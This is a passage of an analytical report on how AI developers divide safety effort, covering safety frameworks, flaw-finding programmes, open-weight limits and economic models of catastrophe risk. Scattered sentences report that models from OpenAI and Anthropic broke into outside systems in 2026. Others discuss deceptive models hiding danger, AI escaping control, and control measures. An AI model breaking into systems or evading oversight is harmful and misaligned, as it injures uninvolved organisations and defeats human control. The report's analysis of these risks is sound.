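Companies can also adopt the same practice without copying one another. The twelve frameworks fulfilled a promise the companies had made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, so government pressure probably explains many of them. This pressure did not always work, since six other signatories had published nothing by the time of the study. OpenAI's first framework is more likely to be a case of copying because it appeared before the summit and shortly after Anthropic's. But OpenAI had announced the team behind it in a statement for an earlier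 government summit in the UK.

Regulation has since become a stronger explanation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for a framework, and California requires large frontier developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines. Since 2023, China's own rules have required Chinese developers to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, regardless of what Anthropic or OpenAI did.

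In other cases, companies react to the same events. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and strengthened their test environments in August 2026. Models from both companies had recently broken into outside systems, so each had enough reason to act even if the other had done nothing.

A company's example can also spread through government. Anthropic committed on its own to accept embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. If rivals now accept such evaluators, the government may deserve most of the credit, but Anthropic may have made them easier to recommend by showing that a company could work with them.

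The clearest evidence of copying would be a burdensome practice that rivals adopt one after another without any law requiring it. A few practices in the index come close, but they have not spread far. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Both had also published a specification of how their models should behave. Only Anthropic had also published its chatbot's standing instructions, although xAI had released some of its own.

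Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. OpenAI and Google loosened parts of their frameworks in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026. One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", but competition, which affected all of these companies, better explains the earlier changes.

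### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several frameworks explicitly address competition between developers. In the version of its policy in force from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" and "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026.

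Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to use "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions", as Stelling and colleagues quote it. The previous version had no such provision. Meta's definition of danger includes the same comparison, since it tests whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 clause has more conditions, including that the company announce any change.

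The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little once a rival has released an equally dangerous model without them. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and 95 would switch to the rival's model if a careful company refused. The careful company's safeguards would stop only five people, while the delay and extra refusals could drive away many legitimate customers. If those customers moved to the less careful rival, the safeguards might increase the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum has likewise noted that fixed thresholds could put developers at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

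Critics object that each company's standard depends on the others'. If one developer releases a dangerous model, a second can cite it as a reason to relax its safeguards, and a third can then cite both. If the first developer later fixes its model, the other two models will still be dangerous. The Future of Life Institute says this encourages a "collective race to the bottom". The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether the rival's model is comparable, and has a commercial interest in concluding that it is.

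The case for a clause is weaker when the rival can still fix the problem. If the dangerous model runs only on the rival's servers, the rival could add safeguards within days, and other developers would do better to warn it than to follow it. The case is stronger when the rival has released the model's weights, because nobody can then recall them.

### The limit set by open-weight models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. The user can run that copy without filters and train it further so that it stops refusing requests. Shared tests such as Petri can reveal problems in an open-weight model, but the developer has to correct those problems before release, and a user may still be able to undo the correction. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral release open-weight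 models, and the Future of Life Institute found that none of the four had published a safety framework.

A safeguard on Claude or ChatGPT prevents an attack only if the attacker can't get similar help from a model without that safeguard. For abilities that only the most capable models have, the protection lasts until an open-weight model catches up. Amodei estimates that Chinese developers, who make many of the leading open-weight models, are 6 to 12 months behind most of the time. If that gap persists, safeguards on a new ability may give defenders about that long to prepare. For abilities that open-weight models already have, safeguards will mostly lead determined attackers to use those models instead, though they may still stop less skilled or less persistent attackers.

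Attackers are already using such models. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. Developers can reduce resale by checking accounts more carefully, but they have no comparable control over open models. The agency also judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the targets could have stopped most of them whichever model the attackers used.

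## Records of work on risks to the public

Safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT can't stop an attacker who uses an open-weight model, but a developer can still help protect the targets. It can repair the software they run, warn them about new attack methods, pay for defences against disease, or study how to help people who lose work to AI. Outsiders can judge the software repairs best, because they can check whether a flaw has a fix.

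### Finding and fixing software flaws

The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in widely used software. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws itself. It says it started there because the same code runs in company systems and critical infrastructure, so one flaw can affect many organisations. In wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, Claude found a critical flaw that could let an attacker forge certificates and pose as a legitimate service.

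Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to these findings. Claude lists candidate flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce each flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
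|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. The running count covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects, whatever their severity, so this rate doesn't apply to the 33,000 serious flaws in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report. The number of those that have been fixed is unknown.

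The fix rate for the 33,000 could be much higher, because a company that finds a flaw in its own code can repair it without waiting for anyone else. CyberScoop reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. But the number of serious flaws could be lower than 33,000 if that figure is based on Claude's own ratings. By May, Claude had rated 6,202 possible flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Of the 1,726 that further analysis had confirmed as real, only 1,094 were that severe, according to The Hacker News.

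Repairs are speeding up, but slowly compared with discovery. The Hacker News counted 97 fixes in May, so maintainers added roughly 90 to 100 a month after that. At that pace, they would need about four years to deal with the reports still open in November. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since fixes always lag behind reports, some of the unreviewed reports will be false alarms, and maintainers will decide that some real flaws aren't worth fixing. But a released fix protects only the people who install it.

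Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report. If so, more compute for searching would mostly lengthen the queue of flaws awaiting review, and the same money would do more good if spent on reviewers or maintainers' time. Delays in reporting matter because an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaws.

OpenAI made its largest commitment of this kind on September 3, 2026, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The company promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its Daybreak cybersecurity models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships, for people who protect essential services. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), OpenAI will start with operators in the United States and later expand abroad.

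A billion dollars of subsidised access can cost OpenAI less than a billion dollars to provide. Suppose a water company receives access with a list price of $100,000, and the compute costs OpenAI $40,000. OpenAI could report either number as its contribution. The number of flaws that water companies and hospitals repair would be a better measure of the programme than its dollar value.

### Reports on misuse

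OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on people they catch using their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. A month later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

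Banning accounts for abuse protects a current system. Publishing details of the abuse can also reduce risks to the public, because other developers and possible victims learn what to look for. However, a count of bans covers only the abuse that a company noticed. If the number doubles, abuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at spotting it. The count also doesn't measure how many banned users carried on with another model.

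### Biological defence

In biology, developers have mainly offered grants, advice and access to their models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life-sciences model, for vetted developers and US government partners who work on biodefence and pandemic preparedness.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to pay for defences that work against any pathogen. Zaremba explains in *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI could help people create many different biological threats, so a defence against one known disease might be useless against the next. His examples of broader defences include protective equipment and systems that clean indoor air. The Foundation also wants to make dangerous materials harder to obtain and to detect outbreaks earlier.

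Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments screen orders for synthetic genes, monitor for new outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment. Making these recommendations takes few of a company's resources, but they could achieve a great deal if a government with a public health budget followed them.

None of this work has an equivalent of the patch count, because success would mean that an outbreak didn't happen. The best available measures are intermediate ones, such as how many gene-synthesis companies screen their orders or how quickly a monitoring system detects a test sample.

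### Jobs and economic disruption

OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 projects on economic opportunity and resilience, led by independent organisations. OpenAI had promised in April to pay others to test, challenge and build on the ideas in its industrial policy paper. The grants may produce useful criticism, but OpenAI chose the recipients and the ideas they would start from.

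Anthropic has its own economic policy framework, which covers how to prepare workers and share the gains from AI. It also publishes the Economic Index, which uses records of Claude conversations to estimate which occupational tasks people do with AI. Outside economists can't collect these data, so the index may be worth more to them than a modest grant. But it measures how people use Claude, so it doesn't show whether a worker who uses Claude for half of her tasks is about to lose her job or is getting more done.

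These programmes are borderline cases of safety effort. A study of which workers are losing their jobs can help a government reduce harm, but a grant that helps a charity adopt AI mostly spreads the benefits.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The Foundation has far more money than any other funder mentioned so far, nearly all of it held as a stake in OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the Foundation the largest US charity by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year. Almost all of this seems to have been a single round of grants, $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, described in OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Those grants were unrestricted and had little to do with safety.

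The Foundation's best-known promise is $25 billion for health research and AI resilience combined. Associated Press (2025) noted in December 2025 that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would pay. Spending has since risen sharply. By early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). At that rate of approval, it would need nearly 17 years to fulfil the promise, assuming all the grants counted towards it.

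Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who OpenAI says is joining the Foundation to lead its resilience work, wrote in 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That is about 0.5% of the $25 billion. The programme covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only part of the $130 million is for public risks, because the grants for model safety fund technical safety research.

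It is unclear how much of the $130 million has reached recipients, because IT之家's total covers all the Foundation's programmes. In late September, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's essay as the latest news on resilience. The health programme had moved faster. It announced $100 million in April for work on diseases such as Alzheimer's, and in September *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets.

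The Foundation's grants are also weak evidence of how OpenAI divides its own effort. They come from the Foundation's wealth, so a larger grant for air filters doesn't take chips or engineers away from work on ChatGPT. Zaremba's move is a clearer case of OpenAI giving up a scarce resource.

### Whether resilience is the neglected defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with advanced AI, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case aligning models and keeping them away from dangerous people will leave much of the risk in place. They add that institutions change slowly, so reforms have to begin early. They still want alignment research as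 one part of a broad set of defences.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued for helping society adapt to AI as well as changing how developers build and release it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that some developers release models without safeguards, and that users can cheaply remove safeguards from other models. Many abilities also have both good and bad uses. For example, a model that refuses to look for software flaws hinders defenders as well as attackers.

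The opposing view is that only the developer can fix a model at its source. OpenAI's early team held a similar view. Zaremba recalls that they thought the benefits of AI depended primarily on solving technical alignment. Governments and charities can buy protective masks but have no way to retrain Claude. When a developer retrains a model that deceives its users, everyone who uses it through the company's servers gets the corrected version, whereas a software patch has to reach thousands of organisations, some of which will never install it.

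This argument is strongest for loss of control. Anthropic acknowledges that the resilience agenda for this risk is "less developed" than those for biology and cybersecurity. Its suggestions so far include ways to detect AI systems that have escaped control and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. If such measures don't exist when a dangerous model appears, the developer's own work on the model will be almost the only protection.

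On cyberattacks, the evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues' view. The UK's cybersecurity agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. Anthropic's patch count also supports their view. Claude found almost 38,000 possible flaws within a year, but there were too few people to check and repair them.

It is harder to establish whether resilience is the *most* neglected defence. Governments and businesses already spend heavily on public health and network security, although they don't call it AI resilience. UK searches for the term rose 4,500% in a year, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). Even if society as a whole neglects resilience, a developer might be right to fund resilience work while keeping its alignment researchers on its own models, where few others can replace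 them.

### Safety, product or influence

Much of this work also benefits the companies. One test of how far a programme reflects concern for safety is whether the company would run it even if it brought no customers or goodwill. Nobody can observe this directly, but the programme's design gives some clues, such as whether recipients have to use the company's own product, and whether the company pays for the dull work and publishes unflattering results.

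| Programme | What the company gains | Would it continue without customers or goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search for open-source flaws | Publicity for Claude; safer software for its own use | Probably, on a smaller scale |
| OpenAI's Daybreak subsidies | Users for its security products; goodwill after the Hugging Face breach | Unlikely at $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense | Government and scientific users | Doubtful in this form |
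| Misuse reports | Lower legal risk; a reputation for vigilance | The bans, yes; the publications, less certainly |
| OpenAI's economic policy grants | Influence on the debate; goodwill | Doubtful |
| OpenAI Foundation's community grants | Goodwill | Uncertain |

These answers are judgments, and a reader with more information might change several of them. Anthropic's search for flaws does fairly well because the company pays outside firms to check Claude's findings and shows that most reported flaws still have no known fix. A company interested only in publicity would have reported only the number of discoveries. Daybreak does worse because its subsidy consists of OpenAI's own products, and a utility that trains its staff on them may later become a paying customer. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) avoids that problem because it announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits and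 leaves them free to use any company's tools or none. This rules out the search for customers as a motive, but the grants can still earn goodwill.

A programme that fails the test can still do a lot of good. A hospital that blocks an attack with subsidised software is just as safe whatever OpenAI's motive. The test is more useful for predicting which programmes will last, because a company that acts mainly for publicity has less reason to continue once attention moves elsewhere.

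The test also misses policy influence. A company could lobby for rules that handicap its rivals without increasing its sales or improving its reputation. For policy work, it makes more sense to ask whether the proposal would burden the company itself. Anthropic's framework would let the government block dangerous models and fine developers in proportion to their global revenue. It would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, by companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic is well above both financial thresholds, so the rules would bind it while exempting smaller competitors.

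## Economic models of how to divide effort

A developer that repairs open-source software or publishes a safety tool pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Economists call such effects on people outside the company, whether good or bad, spillovers. Economic models can show how spillovers, competition and timing might affect how developers divide safety effort, but the models' numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check.

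### Spillovers

Suppose a developer has a small safety team free for a month. If the team works on the developer's own product, it prevents 3 units of harm, 2 of which would have fallen on the developer through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. If the team works on a method that every developer can use, it prevents 5 units of harm, only 1 of which would have fallen on the developer. The developer therefore gains more from the product work, even though the shared method would benefit society more.

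Liability may not change the company's choice. Suppose 2 of the 5 units of harm would have come from the company's own models and 3 from its rivals'. If courts made every developer pay in full for the harm its models cause, the product work would be worth 3 to the company and the shared method 2, so it would still choose the product. But its rivals would save 3 by using the method, so they would have a reason to help pay for it. The table also shows two other changes to the original example, goodwill for publishing the method and a government subsidy.

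| Change | Value of product work to the company | Value of the shared method to the company | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | Product |
| Full liability for harm from its own models | 3 | 2 | Product |
| Full liability, and rivals pay 1.5 for the method | 3 | 3.5 | Shared method |
| Goodwill worth 1.5 for publishing the method | 2 | 2.5 | Shared method |
| Subsidy of 1.5 for shared work | 2 | 2.5 | Shared method |

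The subsidy costs the government 1.5 and prevents 2 more units of harm than the product work would have. In practice, the government would also have to recognise shared work, and a company could describe ordinary product work as shared to claim the money. Concern for reputation can also lead companies to favour product work if customers notice a safer product but not a published method.

Real liability is often weaker than in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. This is more true of many public risks than of a chatbot's bad advice to one user, so liability probably favours work on current systems.

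Whether a company underinvests in safety can also depend on its place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefit its safety work creates. Frontier developers are often in the supplier's position.

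Someone must also pay for shared research before anyone knows whether it will work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this upfront cost, together with spillovers, probably leads to too little exploratory safety research. One remedy would be to require developers to insure through a mutual, an insurer they own together. The mutual could fund research for all its members, and none could benefit without contributing.

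### Gan's model of one developer

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built the most detailed of these models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks where a developer should find compute for extra safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field.

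At "full speed", the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Its total compute doubles every six months, and capability research speeds up as the models that help with it improve. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so the developer has to quadruple its research compute to double the pace of research.

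The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, the hazard, is:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

In this model, h is the hazard from using a model at the current level of capability for a month, k is the hazard from each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both hazards grow as models become more capable, and safety knowledge reduces both at every later stage. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If H is about 1.39, the probability is 75%, and halving H would lower it to 50%.

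A regulator tries to minimize this probability within two limits. A "service budget" caps the value customers can lose compared with full-speed development. In the main results, the cap is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. A deadline also prevents any level of capability from arriving more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

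#### Customers or capability research

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the original schedule, but customers get less service until the takeoff period ends. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share of compute, but every improvement arrives later. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger at each level. In the baseline, the benefit of added safety knowledge outweighs the harm of longer exposure, and moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces the hazard by 25% more than moving a unit from customers.

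That advantage has to be weighed against what customers lose from the delay, which depends on how much extra compute they can use at the end. The developer then no longer needs capability research, so half of its compute becomes free. If customers can use all of that half, their share rises from 45% to 95%, and each month of delay deprives them of a lot. If they can use none of it, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less by waiting.

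Gan measures the value of services by the square root of the compute behind them, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If the compute for extra safety research is taken from customers at a constant rate, they have 35.2% of compute during the takeoff period. The end of that period would then raise the value of their services by √(0.95 / 0.352) − 1, or 64%, if they can use all the freed compute, and by 13% if they can use none. Capability research is the better source of compute for the extra safety research when this rise is below 34%, which corresponds to a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period, and customers are the better source when it is higher.

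#### Why early spending helps

With the baseline budget, compute taken from customers can support a constant safety share of 14.8%, up from 5%. Spending most of the same budget early works better because the knowledge gained provides protection for the rest of the takeoff period. Customers also lose less when the developer takes compute from them early, because it then has fewer chips and weaker models.

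The best early plan initially devotes more than a third of compute to safety research, then lowers the share in steps to 5% by the midpoint of the capability scale. Because progress accelerates, that midpoint comes after about 15 of the 18 months, so "early" covers most of the period. A simpler plan, which devotes 26% for roughly the first year and 5% afterwards, does nearly as well. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 52%.

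The table shows the results for two starting assumptions about the danger at full speed.

| Plan | Catastrophe probability, high-risk case | Catastrophe probability, lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 25% |
| Constant extra safety research, paid for by customers | 58% | 16% |
| Early extra safety research, paid for by customers | 51% | 14% |
| Best plan that may also cut capability research, if customers cannot use the freed compute | 50% | 13% |

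At this budget, timing therefore matters more than cutting capability research. With a service budget three times as large, cutting capability research early in the period adds two percentage points of protection even if customers can use all the freed compute, and almost eight if they can use none of it.

#### What the results depend on

The figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which also judged that a strict system of safety cases would reduce the probability to 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive safety research must be for the pause to have this effect. The conclusion that safety research works well therefore comes largely from an assumption that it does. The early plan would leave the probability at 58% if the pause reduced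 it only to 50%, and at 43% if the pause reduced it to 30%.

The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value for more capable models, although the experiments on carry-over give reason to doubt this. In one variant, the protection from knowledge gained at the start falls by half by the end of the takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is then 87%, and constant extra safety research reduces it only to 77%. In another variant, the danger continues after the takeoff period instead of ending then, and the probability of catastrophe under the same research plan is above 99%.

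Whether the compute should come from capability research or from customers depends on the assumptions. If capability research takes more than 64% of compute at full speed, it is the better source however much of the freed compute customers can use later, because losing one percentage point of compute then slows research less. If it takes less than 42%, customers are the better source even if they can use none of the freed compute. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

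The result also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers, which is an assumption rather than a measurement. Replacing the square root with a fourth root raises the threshold so far that the spending should always come out of capability research. The finding that early spending helps holds under more of these changes than the exact percentages or the answer about where the spending should come from.

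### Competition between developers

A deadline is a crude way to model competition because real rivals react to each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explained that if one company moves faster by spending less on safety, the others fall behind and have a reason to spend less too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, less of it goes to safety and more to speed.

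Government money can make this worse if it subsidises the wrong thing. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found that when safety greatly reduces performance, compute subsidies that bring rivals closer together lead them to cut corners. A subsidy for a shared safety method, as in the invented example, would not necessarily have this effect, because it pays for safety work rather than general computing power.

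In Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three developers race, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. Each developer considers only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but gains the full advantage of arriving earlier, including a better chance of leading the market. The model is set so that racing gives the same 18-month period and 75% probability as before. A common limit on capability research, chosen to best serve the three developers together, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%. If only one developer slowed to that limit, the probability would fall to 57%.

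The companies also respond to better safety research by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept their original speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would put more compute into capability research, so the probability would fall only to 66%. Across the higher levels of productivity tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. A good safety method is therefore likely to reduce risk by less than a test at constant speed would suggest.

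### Work that companies would have done anyway

Safety work by one group can also lead another to do less of it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written after the Hugging Face breach, describes two ways this could happen. In the first, a company funds safety work because it protects the company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits, and it keeps doing so until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on capability. If a donor pays for work that the company would have funded itself, the company can spend the money on something else.

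Warning signs are the second mechanism, which the post compares to a thermostat. An incident makes companies, governments and the public more aware of danger, so they put more effort into safety. Incidents then become less frequent, people worry less and the effort declines. Work that prevents a small incident may therefore replace work that the incident would have prompted. This effort may not be enough, because people respond to the danger they can see, and a deceptive model could hide the rest.

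In the invented example, the company would do the product work for its own benefit as long as it cost less than 2. A donor who paid for that work would add almost nothing, and would do better to fund the shared method, which the company would otherwise neglect.

The post lists several kinds of work to which the objection mostly does not apply. One is ambitious alignment research, which has little commercial value and prevents few incidents now because it may help only with much later systems. Another is research on how countries could verify an AI treaty. A third is policy advocacy, which can change the rules under which companies choose their safety effort, although companies may respond by lobbying more. The objection may also not apply to work at a company if the person doing it cares about real dangers and would otherwise be replaced by someone who only improves the visible safety scores.

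The cases from 2026 support part of this argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic both put more effort into safety after that summer's breaches. But Anthropic had begun moving staff to security earlier, so incidents do not explain all of its effort. Companies also respond late, so a safeguard that arrives a year before a company would have built it protects people for that year, even if it makes no difference afterwards.

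More controversially, the post suggests that companies should perhaps not use control, the methods that stop a misaligned model from doing harm, until models could take over without it. The argument is that preventing smaller incidents also removes warnings that could lead to government action. Waiting would expose the targets of those incidents to harm that the company could have prevented. It also requires knowing when models become able to take over, and a developer that got this wrong could lose control of its models before it started using these methods.

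#### Safer systems and riskier choices

*Notes on risk compensation*, another forum post, examines a related effect with a simple model. Drivers may go faster once their cars are safer, and a developer may likewise release a more capable model once it has better safeguards. In the model, a developer chooses a level of capability, C, and outsiders determine the amount of safety work, S. The probability of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the developer chooses C to maximise:

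e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without the new AI than a catastrophe. If k is positive and S is greater than k, the developer's best choice is C = S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it chooses C = 1 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%. If outsiders double S to 4, the developer raises C to 3 and the chance falls to 47%. With k = 0, the developer's increase in C exactly offsets any increase in S, so the chance stays at 37% however much safety work outsiders do.

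This extreme result depends on the benefits of capability having no upper limit. Once a developer has reached the highest level of capability it wants or can build, further safety work raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Better safeguards also do little to speed up a developer that safety concerns are not holding back much. The post's author thought this was the case for AI at the time but might change. The training pauses of 2026 suggest that it has begun to change, so developers may now be more likely to respond to better safeguards by going faster.

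A legal cap on capability avoids this problem because the developer cannot respond by exceeding it. Tests can also avoid it by correcting a developer's belief that its model is safer than it is. One commenter on the post argued that much technical safety research works the same way, since it gives developers a common picture of the danger.

### Spending now or later

In Gan's baseline, a given share of compute produces safety knowledge at the same rate throughout the takeoff period. This assumption may be wrong if AI takes over more of the research. The "safety tax" is one way to think about timing. It is the extra effort a developer needs to make a system safe as well as capable, and it rises if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research.

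Suppose a developer needs one hour of safety research for every four hours of capability research, so safety takes up 20% of its research time. AI then makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research only five times as fast. Four hours of capability research now produce ten times as much progress, which needs ten times as much safety work. At five times the speed, that work takes two hours, so the required share rises to 33%. If safety research instead became 20 times as fast, half an hour would be enough and the share would fall to 11%.

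The tax is plausibly highest in the middle of AI's development. Systems about as capable as people have few ways to cause a global catastrophe on their own, especially if their developers watch them closely. By the time AI is vastly more capable than people, researchers and earlier AI systems may have worked out reliable ways to build safe minds. Between these stages, models could be dangerous before those methods exist. AI may also automate capability research before safety research, because success in capability research is easier to measure. Even within safety research, AI agents have so far done best where good benchmarks exist.

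If this is right, developers should still work on the early systems, because later work can't prevent harm those systems have already caused. They should also use the time to prepare for the peak, for example by building better measures of safety that AI agents can work towards and by negotiating agreements to slow down when the tax is high. Routine experiments that agents will soon do for much less money could wait, unless a current system needs the results.

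This partly conflicts with the advice to put compute into safety research early. In Gan's baseline, safety research's share falls relative to customers' share. Gan finds that rising productivity can reverse this pattern only if safety research becomes more than about 3.2 times as productive over the takeoff period. Even that might not be enough, because knowledge gained early also protects against more of the danger. AI agents could plausibly bring a larger increase in productivity, but nobody has measured one for safety research as a whole.

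Waiting also carries a risk that the model leaves out, which is that the developer may not provide the compute later. Chip time can't be stored, so a developer that waits has to promise safety researchers future compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team received far less than it expected from such a promise, and a company in a close race might have even more reason to break one when the compute is most valuable.

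### The missing model of other developers' systems

None of these models lets a developer divide safety effort between its own systems and a rival's. Gan's first model has only one developer. In the three-company race, every company has the same fixed safety share, and none can spend anything on another's safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let firms divide resources between speed and safety, but not between their own safety and other firms' safety.

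Some models don't include a choice about safety effort. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate that neither can change. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise takes the pace of safety learning as given and leaves companies' own investment to later work.

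Economic models also mostly leave out the other divisions. Gan's model has a single stock of safety knowledge, so it can't distinguish a classifier that protects today's customers from research on a future AI model's hidden goals. It also leaves out work to reduce public risks, such as repairing software or improving defences against disease.

The three-company race does suggest why a selfish developer might help its rivals. Because a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three, each company faces three equal sources of danger. A method that cut the hazard by 10% at all three would therefore remove three times as much danger for each company as one that cut only its own by 10%. But the rivals might respond by racing faster, and a rival that had saved money on safety research could spend it on capability.

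Modeling this choice would require estimates of how many rivals adopt a shared method, how much faster they then move, and how many attackers switch to an open-weight model that lacks it. Developers could partly estimate the first by asking other companies whether they use a published tool. The second would be much harder to measure, because companies rarely explain how fast they would have moved without a particular safeguard.

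## Ethical arguments about who is owed safety effort

An economic model can estimate which division of effort prevents the most harm, but it normally counts a harm the same whoever suffers it. Many people believe that a company owes more to certain people, such as those who trusted its product or those it put in danger. The duties of this kind that a developer accepts affect whether most of its safety effort should go to its current systems, their successors or other developers' systems.

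### People whom the product harms

The argument for putting current users first has two premises:

1. A company has a stronger duty to prevent harm from its own product than harm from other causes.
2. People who already use the product rely on the company's assurances, and some of them are coming to harm now.
3. Therefore, the company should protect its current users before it spends safety effort on anyone else.

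The first premise is familiar from product safety. A carmaker that has sold cars with faulty brakes should fix them before it pays for safer roads. But this premise gives a company no reason to put its users ahead of other victims. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems in 2026, they harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part in a test. The premise also gives no reason to put present victims ahead of future ones, since a successor will be the company's own product too.

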